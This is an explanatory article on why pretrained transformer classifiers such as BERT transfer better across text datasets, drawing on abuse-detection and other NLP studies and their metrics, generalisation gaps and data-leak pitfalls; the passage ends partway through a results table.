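# Why pretrained transformer classifiers generalise better across datasets

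## What does it mean for a text classifier to generalise across datasets?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or a favourable or unfavourable review. Most classifiers learn from examples. People label thousands of texts, and a training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. This is called supervised learning, and the collection of labelled texts is called a dataset.

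A classifier trained on one dataset usually does worse on another dataset for the same task. The drop tends to be smaller for BERT and its relatives than for older designs. These neural networks learn first from large amounts of ordinary, unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining, and only then from labelled examples. The leading explanation for their advantage is pretraining. Judging that explanation requires knowing what each kind of classifier has learned before it is trained on labelled examples, and what its performance on the new dataset is being compared with.

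### Why a held-out test is not enough

The standard check is to shuffle the dataset, set aside perhaps a fifth of it, train the classifier on the rest and score it on the part set aside. This catches plain memorisation. But *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) points out that it assumes the training texts, the test texts and all future texts come from the same distribution. A random split ensures this only for the training and test texts, which share any peculiarities of the dataset.

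Abuse detection, the main testing ground for cross-dataset work, clearly shows how classifiers can learn patterns specific to one dataset. Abusive posts make up less than 3% of social media content, so dataset builders search for slurs or hashtags, or follow users already known to post hate, instead of sampling at random. A classifier can then learn patterns created by this selection as well as signs of abuse. In the Waseem dataset, a widely used set of tweets labelled for racism and sexism, "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with hateful posts. Yin and Zubiaga report that two users wrote 65% of the dataset's hate speech, and that their tweets appear in both the training and test portions. A classifier that learns those two users' style will score well on the test portion, but this won't help it detect abuse in other people's posts.

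Datasets also reflect when and where their text was posted. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combines 13 datasets, including one on the 2020 US presidential election and another on prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic. It excludes non-Twitter data because tweets are shorter than posts elsewhere and have their own conventions.

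Labels also depend on the annotators and the rules they follow. *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) describes 2,161 tweets in African American Vernacular English in the Davidson dataset, another Twitter collection. Annotators had marked them as offensive or hateful for containing the n-word, although the writers were using it informally and as a sign of belonging. Even when annotators are careful, their guidelines can differ. Under the Waseem guidelines, using a sexist or racial slur is grounds for a positive label, while under the Davidson guidelines an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The same tweet could therefore be given opposite labels in the two datasets, each correct under that dataset's guidelines.

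A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but not in general. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) attribute much of the fragility of language models to such patterns. They consider a classifier f trained on texts and labels (x, y) from a distribution D, and define its robustness as its performance on pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′, for instance the expected share of cases in which f(x′) = y′. The test data are not used in training. If the classifier can adjust to D′ before it is tested, the problem is called domain adaptation.

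In practice, D is the source dataset the classifier trains on, and D′ is a target dataset that someone else collected. Intra-dataset performance is the classifier's score on held-out source examples, and cross-dataset performance is its score on the target.

### What each kind of classifier learns, and when

The oldest design still in regular use turns each text into a bag of words, which records how often each vocabulary word occurs but not the order. A support vector machine (SVM) then finds the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin. A linear SVM gives each word a weight, positive for words that point to abuse and negative for the rest. Joachims made the early case for using SVMs on text in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*. The later SVM that Swamy and colleagues used gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset, and it can count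 short runs of words or characters (n-grams) as well as single words. Such a classifier learns everything from the labelled dataset, so if "vermin" never occurs in the training tweets, the word-based version has no weight for it and ignores it.

Static word embeddings supply some of that missing knowledge. An embedding represents a word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which an algorithm can learn from unlabelled text. *Better Word Embeddings by Disentangling Contextual n-Gram Information* (2019) describes the main methods. The CBOW version of word2vec learns to predict a word from its neighbours, while the skip-gram version learns to predict the neighbours from the word. GloVe uses counts of how often words occur together across the whole corpus. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned something about "rats" may apply it to "vermin"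 without any labelled examples containing "vermin". However, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "Skype" used as a code word for an ethnic group gets the same vector as "Skype" the software.

The name fastText refers to both a classifier and a set of pretrained word vectors, so a table that lists "fastText" as a baseline may mean a model with or without pretraining. The classifier, described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016), averages the vectors of the words in a text and passes the average to a linear classifier. It learns the word vectors from scratch on the labelled data, and Joulin and colleagues suggest that this lack of pretrained embeddings may explain a difference of about 1% in accuracy from rival networks. The pretrained vectors, described in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016), are learned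 from unlabelled text. Each word's vector is the sum of vectors for its fragments of three to six characters, so "idi0t" still shares some fragments with "idiot".

Averaging loses word order, and recurrent and convolutional networks were the usual ways to capture it. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text word by word and updates an internal state, using learned gates to control what it keeps and drops. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors over neighbouring words. Some designs combine the two. Yin and Zubiaga describe one that extracts patterns two to four words long and then feeds them to a simpler variant of the LSTM. These networks usually start from pretrained word vectors, but the layers that learn how words combine are trained from scratch on the labelled dataset. In the LSTM of Swamy and colleagues, for example, those layers sit above a bottom layer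 of frozen GloVe vectors learned from 2 billion tweets.

BERT also learns to represent words in context during pretraining. It is a transformer, a network in which every layer recomputes each word's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the other words in the text, with weights that depend on the words themselves. The resulting representations are contextual, so "race" gets one vector in a sentence about athletics and a different one in a sentence about ancestry. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and pretraining sets the values of all these parameters before training on labelled examples begins.

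### Pretraining and fine-tuning, step by step

The main pretraining exercise is a fill-in-the-blank test, described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The procedure first cuts a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It then picks 15% of the positions at random, or about 77 in a passage of 512 tokens. A blank marker replaces the token at 80% of the chosen positions, a random token replaces it at 10%, and the original stays at the remaining 10%. The network processes the altered passage and uses its final vector at each chosen position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the true tokens and adjusts all the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. It repeats this process for a million batches.

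The 80/10/10 rule is used because the blank marker never occurs in the texts that the finished classifier will process, so a network trained only on blanks would be tuned to inputs that the classifier never receives.

In BERT's second training exercise, the network received two passages and predicted whether the second followed the first in the original text, as it did in half of the pairs. The text for both exercises came from about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Nobody had to label any of it, because the correct answers came from the text itself.

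Fine-tuning turns this network into a classifier. A developer loads the pretrained weights and adds one new layer, which takes as input the final vector of a special token placed at the start of every text. For a two-way decision with BERT's base version, the new layer adds 1,536 weights (2 × 768) to the existing 110 million. For each labelled text, the new layer outputs a probability for each label, and the training algorithm adjusts all the weights, including the pretrained ones, according to the error. Devlin and colleagues made only three passes through the labelled data for the sentence-level tasks in their main benchmark, with very small adjustments at each step. But fine-tuning uses the same labels from the same source dataset as an SVM would, so the classifier can learn the same spurious correlations.

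RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT had been badly undertrained. They increased the pretraining text from 16GB to more than 160GB, adding news articles, web pages and stories. They also trained for longer and in larger batches, dropped the task of predicting whether one passage followed another, and masked different words each time a passage was repeated. ALBERT instead uses the same set of weights in all its layers, which makes the model file much smaller. Both are fine-tuned in the same way as BERT.

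### Train on one, test on all

Cross-dataset experiments first need a common set of labels, because each dataset uses its own. Swamy and colleagues reduced four Twitter datasets to two classes, abusive and benign. The abusive class combined "racism" and "sexism" from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, "hate speech" and "offensive language" from Davidson's, and "hateful" and "abusive" from Founta's. Founta's "spam" became benign. The fourth dataset, OLID, already had an offensive/non-offensive split. Antypas and Camacho-Collados wanted only hate speech, so where a dataset separated hateful posts from merely offensive ones, they left out the offensive ones. In Davidson's dataset, that choice affects 19,190 of 24,783 tweets. They also removed near-duplicates, because datasets built with similar search terms can contain the same tweet, and testing a classifier on a tweet from its training data doesn't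 show whether it generalises.

The experimenters then train one classifier on each dataset and score every classifier on the test portion of every dataset. The score is usually macro-F1, since plain accuracy flatters a classifier whenever one class is rare. Take an invented example with 1,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive:

| Invented data | Classifier answers "abusive" | Classifier answers "benign" |
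|---|---|---|
| Truly abusive | 50 | 50 |
| Truly benign | 30 | 870 |

Accuracy is (50 + 870) / 1,000, or 92%. For the abusive class, precision (the share of flagged posts that deserved it) is 50/80 = 0.625, and recall (the share of abusive posts that the classifier caught) is 50/100 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.556

The same calculation for the benign class, with precision 870/920 and recall 870/900, gives an F1 of 0.956. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two class scores, 0.756, or 75.6 on the 0–100 scale used below. A classifier that labels every post benign would have 90% accuracy on these posts but a macro-F1 of only 47.4.

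A tiny class can swing macro-F1. When Swamy and colleagues kept the three original labels of the Waseem and Hovy data, their SVM reached 89% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 57. Only 17 racist tweets were still available for download, so a third of the macro-F1 score depended on the three or four in the test portion.

With the labels merged into two classes, the macro-F1 scores of their fine-tuned BERT models form this matrix:

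| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | **87.6** | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | **93.5** | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | **93.4** | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | **77.4** |

The bold diagonal holds the intra-dataset scores, and the other cells hold the cross-dataset scores. Each row shows how well a dataset works as training data. Models trained on Waseem and Hovy average 57 on the other three datasets, while those trained on Davidson average 76. Each column shows how hard a dataset is as a test set, and Founta looks easy for every model except the one trained on Waseem and Hovy. All the models here are BERT, so comparing BERT with an SVM requires a second matrix of SVM scores, with the same datasets, splits and merged labels.

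Merging does not remove the disagreement between annotators, so some of the off-diagonal "errors" are cases where the classifier correctly applies the source dataset's definition of abuse but the target's annotators used a different one.

### Gaps and drops

The generalisation gap is a classifier's intra-dataset performance minus its cross-dataset performance. The gap can mislead when reported alone, because a classifier with a smaller gap can still perform worse on the target dataset. Suppose that hypothetical classifier A scores 90 on its source dataset and 72 on the target, a gap of 18 points, while classifier B scores 68 and 62, a gap of 6. A is the better choice for labelling the target texts, even though its gap is three times as large. Crude models can easily have small gaps. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) expected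 that a bag-of-words model might be stable across distributions because it is too simple to fit any of them closely. A claim that one family of classifiers transfers better than another therefore needs to include the cross-dataset scores as well as the gaps. Effective robustness, a stricter measure, is how far a classifier's cross-dataset score exceeds what its intra-dataset score would predict, based on other models.

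The gap also depends on an arbitrary baseline, the classifier's score on its source dataset. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call this gap the source drop. They also define a target drop, which compares the classifier with one of the same type trained on the target dataset. In their thought experiment, a model scores 90 on its source dataset and 75 on a target, a source drop of 15. If a model trained on the target would score 80 there, the target drop is only 5. If it would score 70, the original model beats it, and the 15-point source drop just means that the target is harder.

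The two measures differ by exactly the difference between the two home scores:

source drop = target drop + (source model's home score − target model's home score)

Founta and OLID in the matrix above show how much the source drop and the target drop can differ. BERT trained on Founta scores 93.4 on Founta and 74.5 on OLID, a source drop of 18.9 points. But BERT trained on OLID scores only 77.4 on OLID, so the target drop is 2.9 points. In the other direction, the two drops have opposite signs. The OLID model scores 14.2 points higher on Founta than on OLID, but still 1.8 points lower than the model trained on Founta.

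Over a full matrix, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because every dataset serves equally often as source and as target. Here both average 18.1 points across the twelve off-diagonal cells. The choice of measure matters when a study reports only a few transfers, or only transfers to difficult test sets. Calderon and colleagues examined more than 14,000 shifts between domains and found that a large source drop often reflected a harder target. For fine-tuned models on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the difference in home scores accounted for 83% of the variation in source drop and 6% of the variation in target drop. The pattern was weaker in sentiment analysis, where the figures were 34% and 8%.

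They prefer the target drop where only one measure is available, but it requires enough labelled target data to train a model, which users often lack. The target-trained model also benefits from quirks of the target dataset. On the Waseem data, which has two prolific authors, any model trained elsewhere scores lower partly because it lacks a shortcut that no classifier should use.

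## Did BERT transfer better between abuse-detection datasets than earlier models?

In the most direct comparison from 2018 to 2021, BERT usually scored higher than earlier models on the new dataset, but its score fell by at least as much as theirs between the original dataset and the new one. Very few studies have tested BERT and earlier models on the same transfers. The belief that BERT transfers better developed in abuse detection during those years, when researchers had just discovered how badly the best hate speech detectors did outside their own datasets. BERT's first cross-dataset scores looked good by comparison, but the old and new scores came from different datasets.

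### The 30-point drops before BERT

Before BERT, the strongest hate speech detectors were recurrent networks or hybrids built around them. One hybrid, the CNN-GRU, combined convolutional and recurrent layers. Yin and Zubiaga recount that it had beaten earlier models on six datasets, each time trained and tested on posts from the same dataset. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues tested it on datasets it had not been trained on. Its macro-F1 fell by more than 30 points, a bigger drop than that of the plain LSTM they also tested.

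Badjatiya and colleagues published a rival two-stage system in 2017. An LSTM learned a vector for each word while being trained to classify tweets as racist, sexist or neither. A gradient-boosted model then classified each tweet from the average of its word vectors, adding up the outputs of many small decision trees that each corrected the errors of the earlier ones. Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 of 93% on the Waseem dataset, but Gröndahl and colleagues failed to reproduce that score.

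Arango, Pérez and Poblete did reproduce it in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* by following the published code exactly, and found the flaw. The code trained the first stage on the whole dataset, including the labels, and separated training from test tweets only for the second stage. If a slur occurred only in test tweets, the labels of those tweets had already influenced its vector.

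They found a different leak in a bidirectional LSTM by Agrawal and Awekar, which had reached 94%. Hateful tweets were in the minority, so the code duplicated them to balance the classes. Yin and Zubiaga explain that it did this before splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies of the same tweet could therefore end up in both sets, and the network only had to recognise the copies in the test set.

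After Arango and colleagues closed these leaks, both systems fell from above 90% F1 to below 80%. On other datasets they scored below 50%. Yin and Zubiaga report a drop of about 30 points for these systems, which is roughly the difference between the corrected and cross-dataset scores. Measured from the published scores, the drop would have been more than 40 points, but the extra ten or so would have reflected faulty testing on the original dataset rather than poor transfer.

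Even the corrected within-dataset scores overstated performance on new users. Arango and colleagues next split the Waseem data by author, so that every test tweet came from a user absent from the training data. Macro-F1 fell below 44%, although the search terms, guidelines and annotators were the same. In their copy of the dataset, one user had written more than 90% of the racist tweets and another had written 40% of the sexist ones. A classifier tested on a different dataset can't use what it learned about those users, and a cross-dataset test can't separate the resulting drop in score from the effects of new topics or labelling rules.

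### BERT on its own datasets

Swamy and colleagues began with a comparison inside each of their four Twitter datasets. Besides the linear SVM, the LSTM with GloVe vectors and BERT, they tested ELMo, an earlier pretrained network built from LSTMs. ELMo's word vectors also depend on the surrounding sentence. The experimenters used ELMo only to supply vectors to a new LSTM, whereas they fine-tuned the whole of BERT. They gave every classifier 80% of each dataset for training, added no hand-made features and tuned each model's settings. The macro-F1 scores were:

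| Trained and tested on | SVM | LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 57.0 | 53.1 | 53.9 | **58.4** |
| Davidson | 72.8 | 74.2 | 68.0 | **77.3** |
| Founta | 65.9 | 67.9 | 67.3 | **69.6** |
| OLID | 70.7 | 74.8 | 72.0 | **77.4** |

When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, BERT came first on all four datasets, and Swamy and colleagues found its lead statistically significant. The lead was modest, between 1.4 and 3.1 points over the runner-up, which was the SVM on the Waseem and Hovy data. ELMo finished behind the GloVe-based LSTM on three of the four datasets and last of all the models on Davidson's, so pretrained contextual vectors did not guarantee a good result even without a change of dataset.

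Most of these scores are lower than those on the diagonal of the BERT matrix in the previous section because the task was harder. The classifiers had to predict each dataset's original labels, and there were three for Waseem and Hovy, three for Davidson and four for Founta. Only OLID had the same two classes in both experiments.

### BERT on other datasets

Swamy and colleagues tested only BERT across datasets, because it had outperformed the other models on every dataset. They wanted to know how well the best available models would perform on other data, and which datasets produced models that generalised well. The table below shows the drops in macro-F1, calculated from their matrix of scores. The first number in each cell is the source drop, measured from BERT's score on the dataset it was trained on. The second is the target drop, measured from the score of a BERT model trained on the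 target dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | – | 34.6 / 40.6 | 29.3 / 35.2 | 27.7 / 17.6 |
| Davidson | 24.2 / 18.3 | – | 1.9 / 1.8 | 25.0 / 8.9 |
| Founta | 32.9 / 27.1 | 17.8 / 17.9 | – | 18.9 / 2.9 |
| OLID | 14.7 / 24.9 | 4.3 / 20.4 | −14.2 / 1.8 | – |

BERT transfers worst from Waseem and Hovy to Davidson, where its score falls from 87.6 to 53.0. Its largest gain is 14.2 points, from OLID to Founta.

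Yin and Zubiaga summarise these results as decreases of 2 to 30 points, but that range is too narrow at both ends. Two of the source drops exceed 30 points, and another is a gain. Using target drops instead removes the gain but raises the largest drop to 40.6 points.

The average drop of 18.1 points is still well below 30, and the review describes BERT's losses as less drastic than those of earlier networks in other studies. But the average depends heavily on the Waseem and Hovy dataset. BERT loses an average of 27.2 points in the six transfers into or out of that dataset, but only 9.0 in the six among Davidson, Founta and OLID.

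The earlier systems were trained on the Waseem data. BERT's three transfers out of that dataset have an average source drop of 30.5 points, about as much as the LSTM-based systems lost. The comparison is loose because Arango and colleagues tested on HatEval, a 2019 competition dataset of tweets about women and immigrants, which Swamy and colleagues did not use. The label sets also differed, and Swamy's copy of the Waseem data had lost nearly all its racist tweets. Even so, the choice of datasets alone could account for the whole improvement from 30 points to 18.

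Older classifiers can also transfer well within some groups of datasets. In a 2019 study by Wiegand and colleagues, which Yin and Zubiaga review, fastText models trained on three datasets (one of them Founta's) scored above 70 F1 when tested on one another's datasets. When either the training or the test data came from outside that group, the scores were around 60 or lower. BERT models trained on other datasets also did best when tested on Founta.

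Swamy and colleagues reported no SVM or LSTM score to compare with BERT's 53.0 on Davidson. Their main conclusion was that the data matters more than the model. Gröndahl and colleagues had already reached a similar view after unimpressive results with ULMFiT, which pretrains an LSTM on general text and then fine-tunes it.

Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Misogyny Detection in Twitter*, nevertheless cited the paper as evidence that BERT was the best model at generalising across kinds of abusive language, although the paper had tested no other model across datasets. They then compared BERT with other models across datasets themselves.

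### Several models on the same datasets

Two of the three researchers, Pamungkas and Patti, had already compared an SVM with an LSTM in *Cross-domain and Cross-lingual Abusive Language Detection* (2019). They used four English Twitter datasets: a harassment collection, Waseem, HatEval and OffensEval (the competition name for OLID). They measured F1 on the abusive class alone, so their scores look lower than the macro-F1 scores above. The LSTM averaged 35.2 over the twelve transfers, and the SVM averaged 29.5.

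The SVM beat the LSTM on four of the twelve transfers, including all three from OffensEval, which had the broadest range of abuse and was the SVM's best training set for every target. When trained on OffensEval and tested on Waseem, the SVM scored 42.2 and the LSTM 34.5. The LSTM beat the SVM by the most when the training data was poorer. When trained on the harassment collection, the SVM found only 2% of the abusive tweets in Waseem and had an F1 of 4.3, compared with 17.9 for the LSTM. Pretraining did not contribute to the LSTM's lead, because the LSTM learned its word vectors only from the labelled data. Pamungkas and Patti had tried GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors but got lower scores.

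The 2020 study added BERT and focused on hostility towards women. Its five datasets were two misogyny collections from competitions called AMI IberEval and AMI EVALITA, the sexism part of Waseem, the part of HatEval about women, and OffensEval. The HatEval and AMI collections shared hundreds of tweets, so Pamungkas and colleagues removed from the training data any tweet that also appeared in another collection's test set. They reported no transfers between the two AMI collections, which left 18 pairs. These are the average F1 scores on the abusive class, with each home score weighted by the number of transfers from that dataset:

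| | SVM | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 64.9 | 67.2 | 71.6 |
| Target dataset | 41.1 | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| Average drop | 23.8 | 22.5 | 24.6 |

BERT has the highest average score on the target datasets, 5.9 points above the SVM and 2.3 above the LSTM. Its lead over the SVM was 6.7 points when the models were tested on the same dataset they were trained on, so most of that lead remained on the target datasets. BERT also has the largest drop between datasets, though only by a point or two. In these data, BERT is a better classifier in general but is not especially resistant to a change of dataset.

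BERT beat the SVM in 13 of the 18 pairs. Its five biggest wins were all by more than 15 points. Trained on the HatEval tweets and tested on the sexism part of Waseem, for example, it scored 44.2 against the SVM's 24.2. The SVM won the other five pairs:

| Trained on | Tested on | SVM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI IberEval | Waseem (sexism) | 42.4 | 34.8 |
| Waseem (sexism) | HatEval (women) | 60.2 | 57.3 |
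| HatEval (women) | OffensEval | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Waseem (sexism) | AMI IberEval | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| OffensEval | HatEval (women) | 60.2 | 59.9 |

The SVM clearly beat BERT only in the first of these transfers, where it found 31% of the sexist tweets and BERT found 23%, with similar precision. The two HatEval results provide little information about either model. Of the 1,472 test tweets, 623 are hateful, so a rule that flags every tweet would have a precision of 42.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 59.5. Both classifiers trained on OffensEval behaved almost exactly like that rule, flagging at least 99% of the hateful tweets with a precision of 43%.

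Flagging every tweet as offensive would score 43.6 on OffensEval, and no classifier trained on another dataset reached that score. BERT models trained on sexism or misogyny found between 5% and 14% of OffensEval's offensive tweets, which include many insults unrelated to women.

BERT beat the LSTM on nine pairs and lost on nine. Seven of the losses came on HatEval and OffensEval, where the scores are hard to interpret. On the other three test sets, BERT beat the LSTM on eight of ten pairs and the SVM on eight of ten. These results also need some care, because a rule that flags everything would score 63.0 on AMI EVALITA, and only one of BERT's three transfers to that dataset scored higher.

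The comparison also depends on the metric. When measured by accuracy instead of F1, the SVM scores higher on ten of the 18 pairs, although BERT's average is slightly higher (67.7% to 66.3%). BERT's advantage on F1 often comes from flagging more tweets. When both classifiers were trained on OffensEval and tested on AMI IberEval, BERT caught 75% of the misogynous tweets and the SVM 48%, but 54% of BERT's flags were correct, against 59% of the SVM's. BERT had the higher F1 (62.6 to 53.2) but the lower accuracy (58.8% to 66.8%). In this case, BERT would suit a moderator who wants to miss as little as possible, but not one who worries about wrongly flagged posts.

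In some transfers, an LSTM could catch up with BERT when it was given a list of abusive words. Pamungkas and colleagues gave the LSTM extra inputs from HurtLex, a lexicon that sorts abusive words into 17 categories, such as ethnic slurs and words related to prostitution. On the same transfer from OffensEval to AMI IberEval, this raised the LSTM's score from 58.2 to 69.5, well above BERT's. From HatEval to AMI IberEval, it lowered the LSTM's score from 62.9 to 60.2, while BERT scored 81.5. HatEval's tweets about women came mostly from the AMI collections, so the datasets in that last transfer are similar even without the duplicates.

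These transfers used a fairly plain linear SVM, so they don't show how well the stronger SVM that Pamungkas and colleagues built for training and testing within AMI IberEval would have transferred. The stronger version used hand-chosen features, including counts of swear words and links and the presence of sexist slurs and words for women. It reached 91.3% accuracy on AMI IberEval, against 86.2% for BERT. An SVM of the same type, retrained on AMI EVALITA, reached only 62.1% against BERT's 71.6%, even though the two collections cover the same subject and came from the same period. Removing the link count alone lowered the IberEval version's score by 5.9 points. Links have no obvious connection with misogyny, so the count may have helped because of how the organisers collected the tweets.

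Yin and Zubiaga conclude that simpler models generally do worse than deep networks, especially BERT and its variants, both on the dataset they were trained on and on others. They list exceptions: logistic regression on short character sequences sometimes beat an LSTM, SVMs sometimes beat both LSTMs and BERT, and fastText sometimes beat BERT in a 2021 study by Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner. They also warn against firm conclusions about which models generalise best. They could cite only four studies that compared several models on a fixed set of datasets, and only two of them, the 2020 misogyny study and the one by Fortuna and colleagues, included BERT.

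## Does the advantage appear in other text tasks when all models face the same test?

In other text tasks, pretrained transformers usually score higher than older models on new datasets, sometimes by a much wider margin than in abuse detection. Their scores also often fall less, but this pattern has many more exceptions. The main evidence is a 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained both kinds of model on the same data and tested them on the same new data.

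### How the 2020 comparison worked

The comparison used seven datasets and two methods to make the training and test data differ. The first method was to pair separate datasets for the same task. SST-2 and IMDb both label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but SST-2 contains short reviews by experts, while IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The second method was to split one dataset by where its texts came from. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon product reviews by type of product, and MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, by genre. They split ReCoRD, which contains reading comprehension questions, into CNN and Daily Mail articles. STS-B, which contains sentence pairs rated by people for similarity of meaning, supplied two sources of news sentences and two of captions.

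These shifts are cleaner than those between abuse datasets because the labels change less in meaning. A favourable Yelp review means much the same thing whether the restaurant is Italian or Japanese, so little of a classifier's drop in score comes from annotators following different rules. The shifts are also milder, since both halves of each split come from the same collection.

The thirteen models included a bag-of-words model and six models that put a network on top of static word embeddings. These six used word2vec or GloVe vectors, which they either averaged or passed through an LSTM or a convolutional network. The transformers were BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The experimenters tuned the models' settings on source data only.

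The MNLI results cover only pretrained transformers, and the Amazon results cover only BERT Base, so neither set of results can show whether pretrained transformers have an advantage over older models.

### Sentence similarity and film reviews

The biggest differences between old and new models appear in sentence similarity. The score is the correlation between a model's ratings and human ones, multiplied by 100, so zero means no correlation. An LSTM with word2vec vectors scored 75.7 on the image captions it was trained on and 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3 respectively. When trained on news headlines, the same LSTM scored 66.2 on headlines and −1.9 on MSRpar, the other source of news sentences.

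BERT Large also did badly on that last transfer, falling 24.7 points from 88.3 to 63.6. The bag-of-words model lost fewer points, 16.7, but it started at only 26.8 and ended at 10.1.

Pretraining may not explain the whole difference here. The older models turned each sentence into a vector separately and then compared the two vectors, whereas the standard way of fine-tuning BERT gives it both sentences at once. A network that can compare the sentences word by word has an advantage in this task even without pretraining.

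The film reviews provide a fairer comparison, because every model classifies a single text. These are the accuracies in both directions for seven of the models:

| | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 |
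| Convolutional, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

All three transformers beat every older model on the new dataset, whether trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2 or the reverse. The lead is clearest for models trained on IMDb, where the GloVe LSTM and BERT Base score within a point of each other on IMDb but almost eight points apart on SST-2.

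The drops are less consistent. From SST-2 to IMDb, the GloVe convolutional network lost 3.8 points, less than BERT Base (4.4) or BERT Large (5.3). This exception disappears with the target drop, which is 10.0 points for the GloVe network, because it scores 91.0 on IMDb when trained there, and 4.3 for BERT Base. From IMDb to SST-2, however, the word2vec convolutional network has a smaller target drop than BERT Base (2.3 points against 4.3). When the drops are averaged over both directions, the choice of measure no longer matters, and the transformers lose less than all the older models.

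In reading comprehension, the drops mostly reflect how hard the questions were rather than differences between the models. From CNN to the Daily Mail, an older system with GloVe vectors lost 9.3 points and BERT Base lost 6.6, while RoBERTa gained 0.7. In the other direction, the older system gained 6.2 points and BERT Base gained 3.6, because the Daily Mail questions were harder for both. Measured by target drop, no model lost more than about two points in either direction. The scores still differed widely. On the Daily Mail questions, the older system got 29.7% of answers exactly right, compared with 46.7% for BERT Base and 72.2% for RoBERTa.

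### When the new data is barely different

On Yelp, most models' scores barely drop when the cuisine changes. The table below gives averages for the three groups of tests that included both old and new models of several types. Each cell gives the average score on the target, followed by the average drop. The averages cover four transfers in sentence similarity, two in film reviews and twelve in restaurant reviews.

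| | Sentence similarity | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 6.0 / 37.5 | 76.1 / 7.2 | 82.9 / 2.5 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 33.3 / 37.2 | 81.0 / 8.4 | 87.6 / 1.3 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 37.8 / 33.5 | 80.5 / 7.4 | 89.4 / 0.7 |
| BERT Base | 79.6 / 8.0 | 87.6 / 4.3 | 90.5 / 0.8 |
| BERT Large | 78.2 / 11.0 | 88.5 / 4.8 | 90.9 / 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.0 / 5.8 | 91.9 / 3.1 | 92.2 / 0.9 |

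On Yelp restaurant reviews, the GloVe convolutional network has a slightly smaller average drop than BERT or RoBERTa, and BERT Base is only about a point more accurate than it on the target. The convolutional network beat BERT Base on four of the twelve transfers, including all three from Chinese restaurants. Differences this small may be due to chance. All but one of the Yelp accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which would fit test sets of 500 reviews, where one point is five reviews.

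RoBERTa scored higher than all seven older models in each of these 18 transfers, but it had a smaller drop than all seven in only seven transfers, six of them in sentence similarity and film reviews. The evidence that pretrained transformers score higher on the target is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have smaller drops. Hendrycks and colleagues were right to say only that the drops are "often" smaller. In abuse detection, too, BERT had the higher average score but not the smaller drop.

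The Amazon results suggest that BERT's stability has limits. BERT Base predicted star ratings almost as well when it moved between men's, women's and baby clothing, but it performed poorly when it moved from baby clothing to music.

### Natural language inference

On sentence-pair tasks, pretrained transformers need to be compared with older models that also read the two sentences together. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) make this comparison in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*. Their version of the task has three labels, including a separate one for contradictions. Besides BERT Base, they trained five models, including a bidirectional LSTM that encodes each sentence separately and ESIM, which matches words across the two sentences. They also tested a version of ESIM that receives ELMo's contextual vectors.

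Their datasets were SNLI, with sentences based on photo captions, MultiNLI (the full name of MNLI), with several genres of speech and writing, and SICK, whose creators generated sentence pairs automatically from captions and video descriptions. SICK served only as a test set because it is small. The accuracies were:

| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM | ESIM | ESIM with ELMo | BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
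| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
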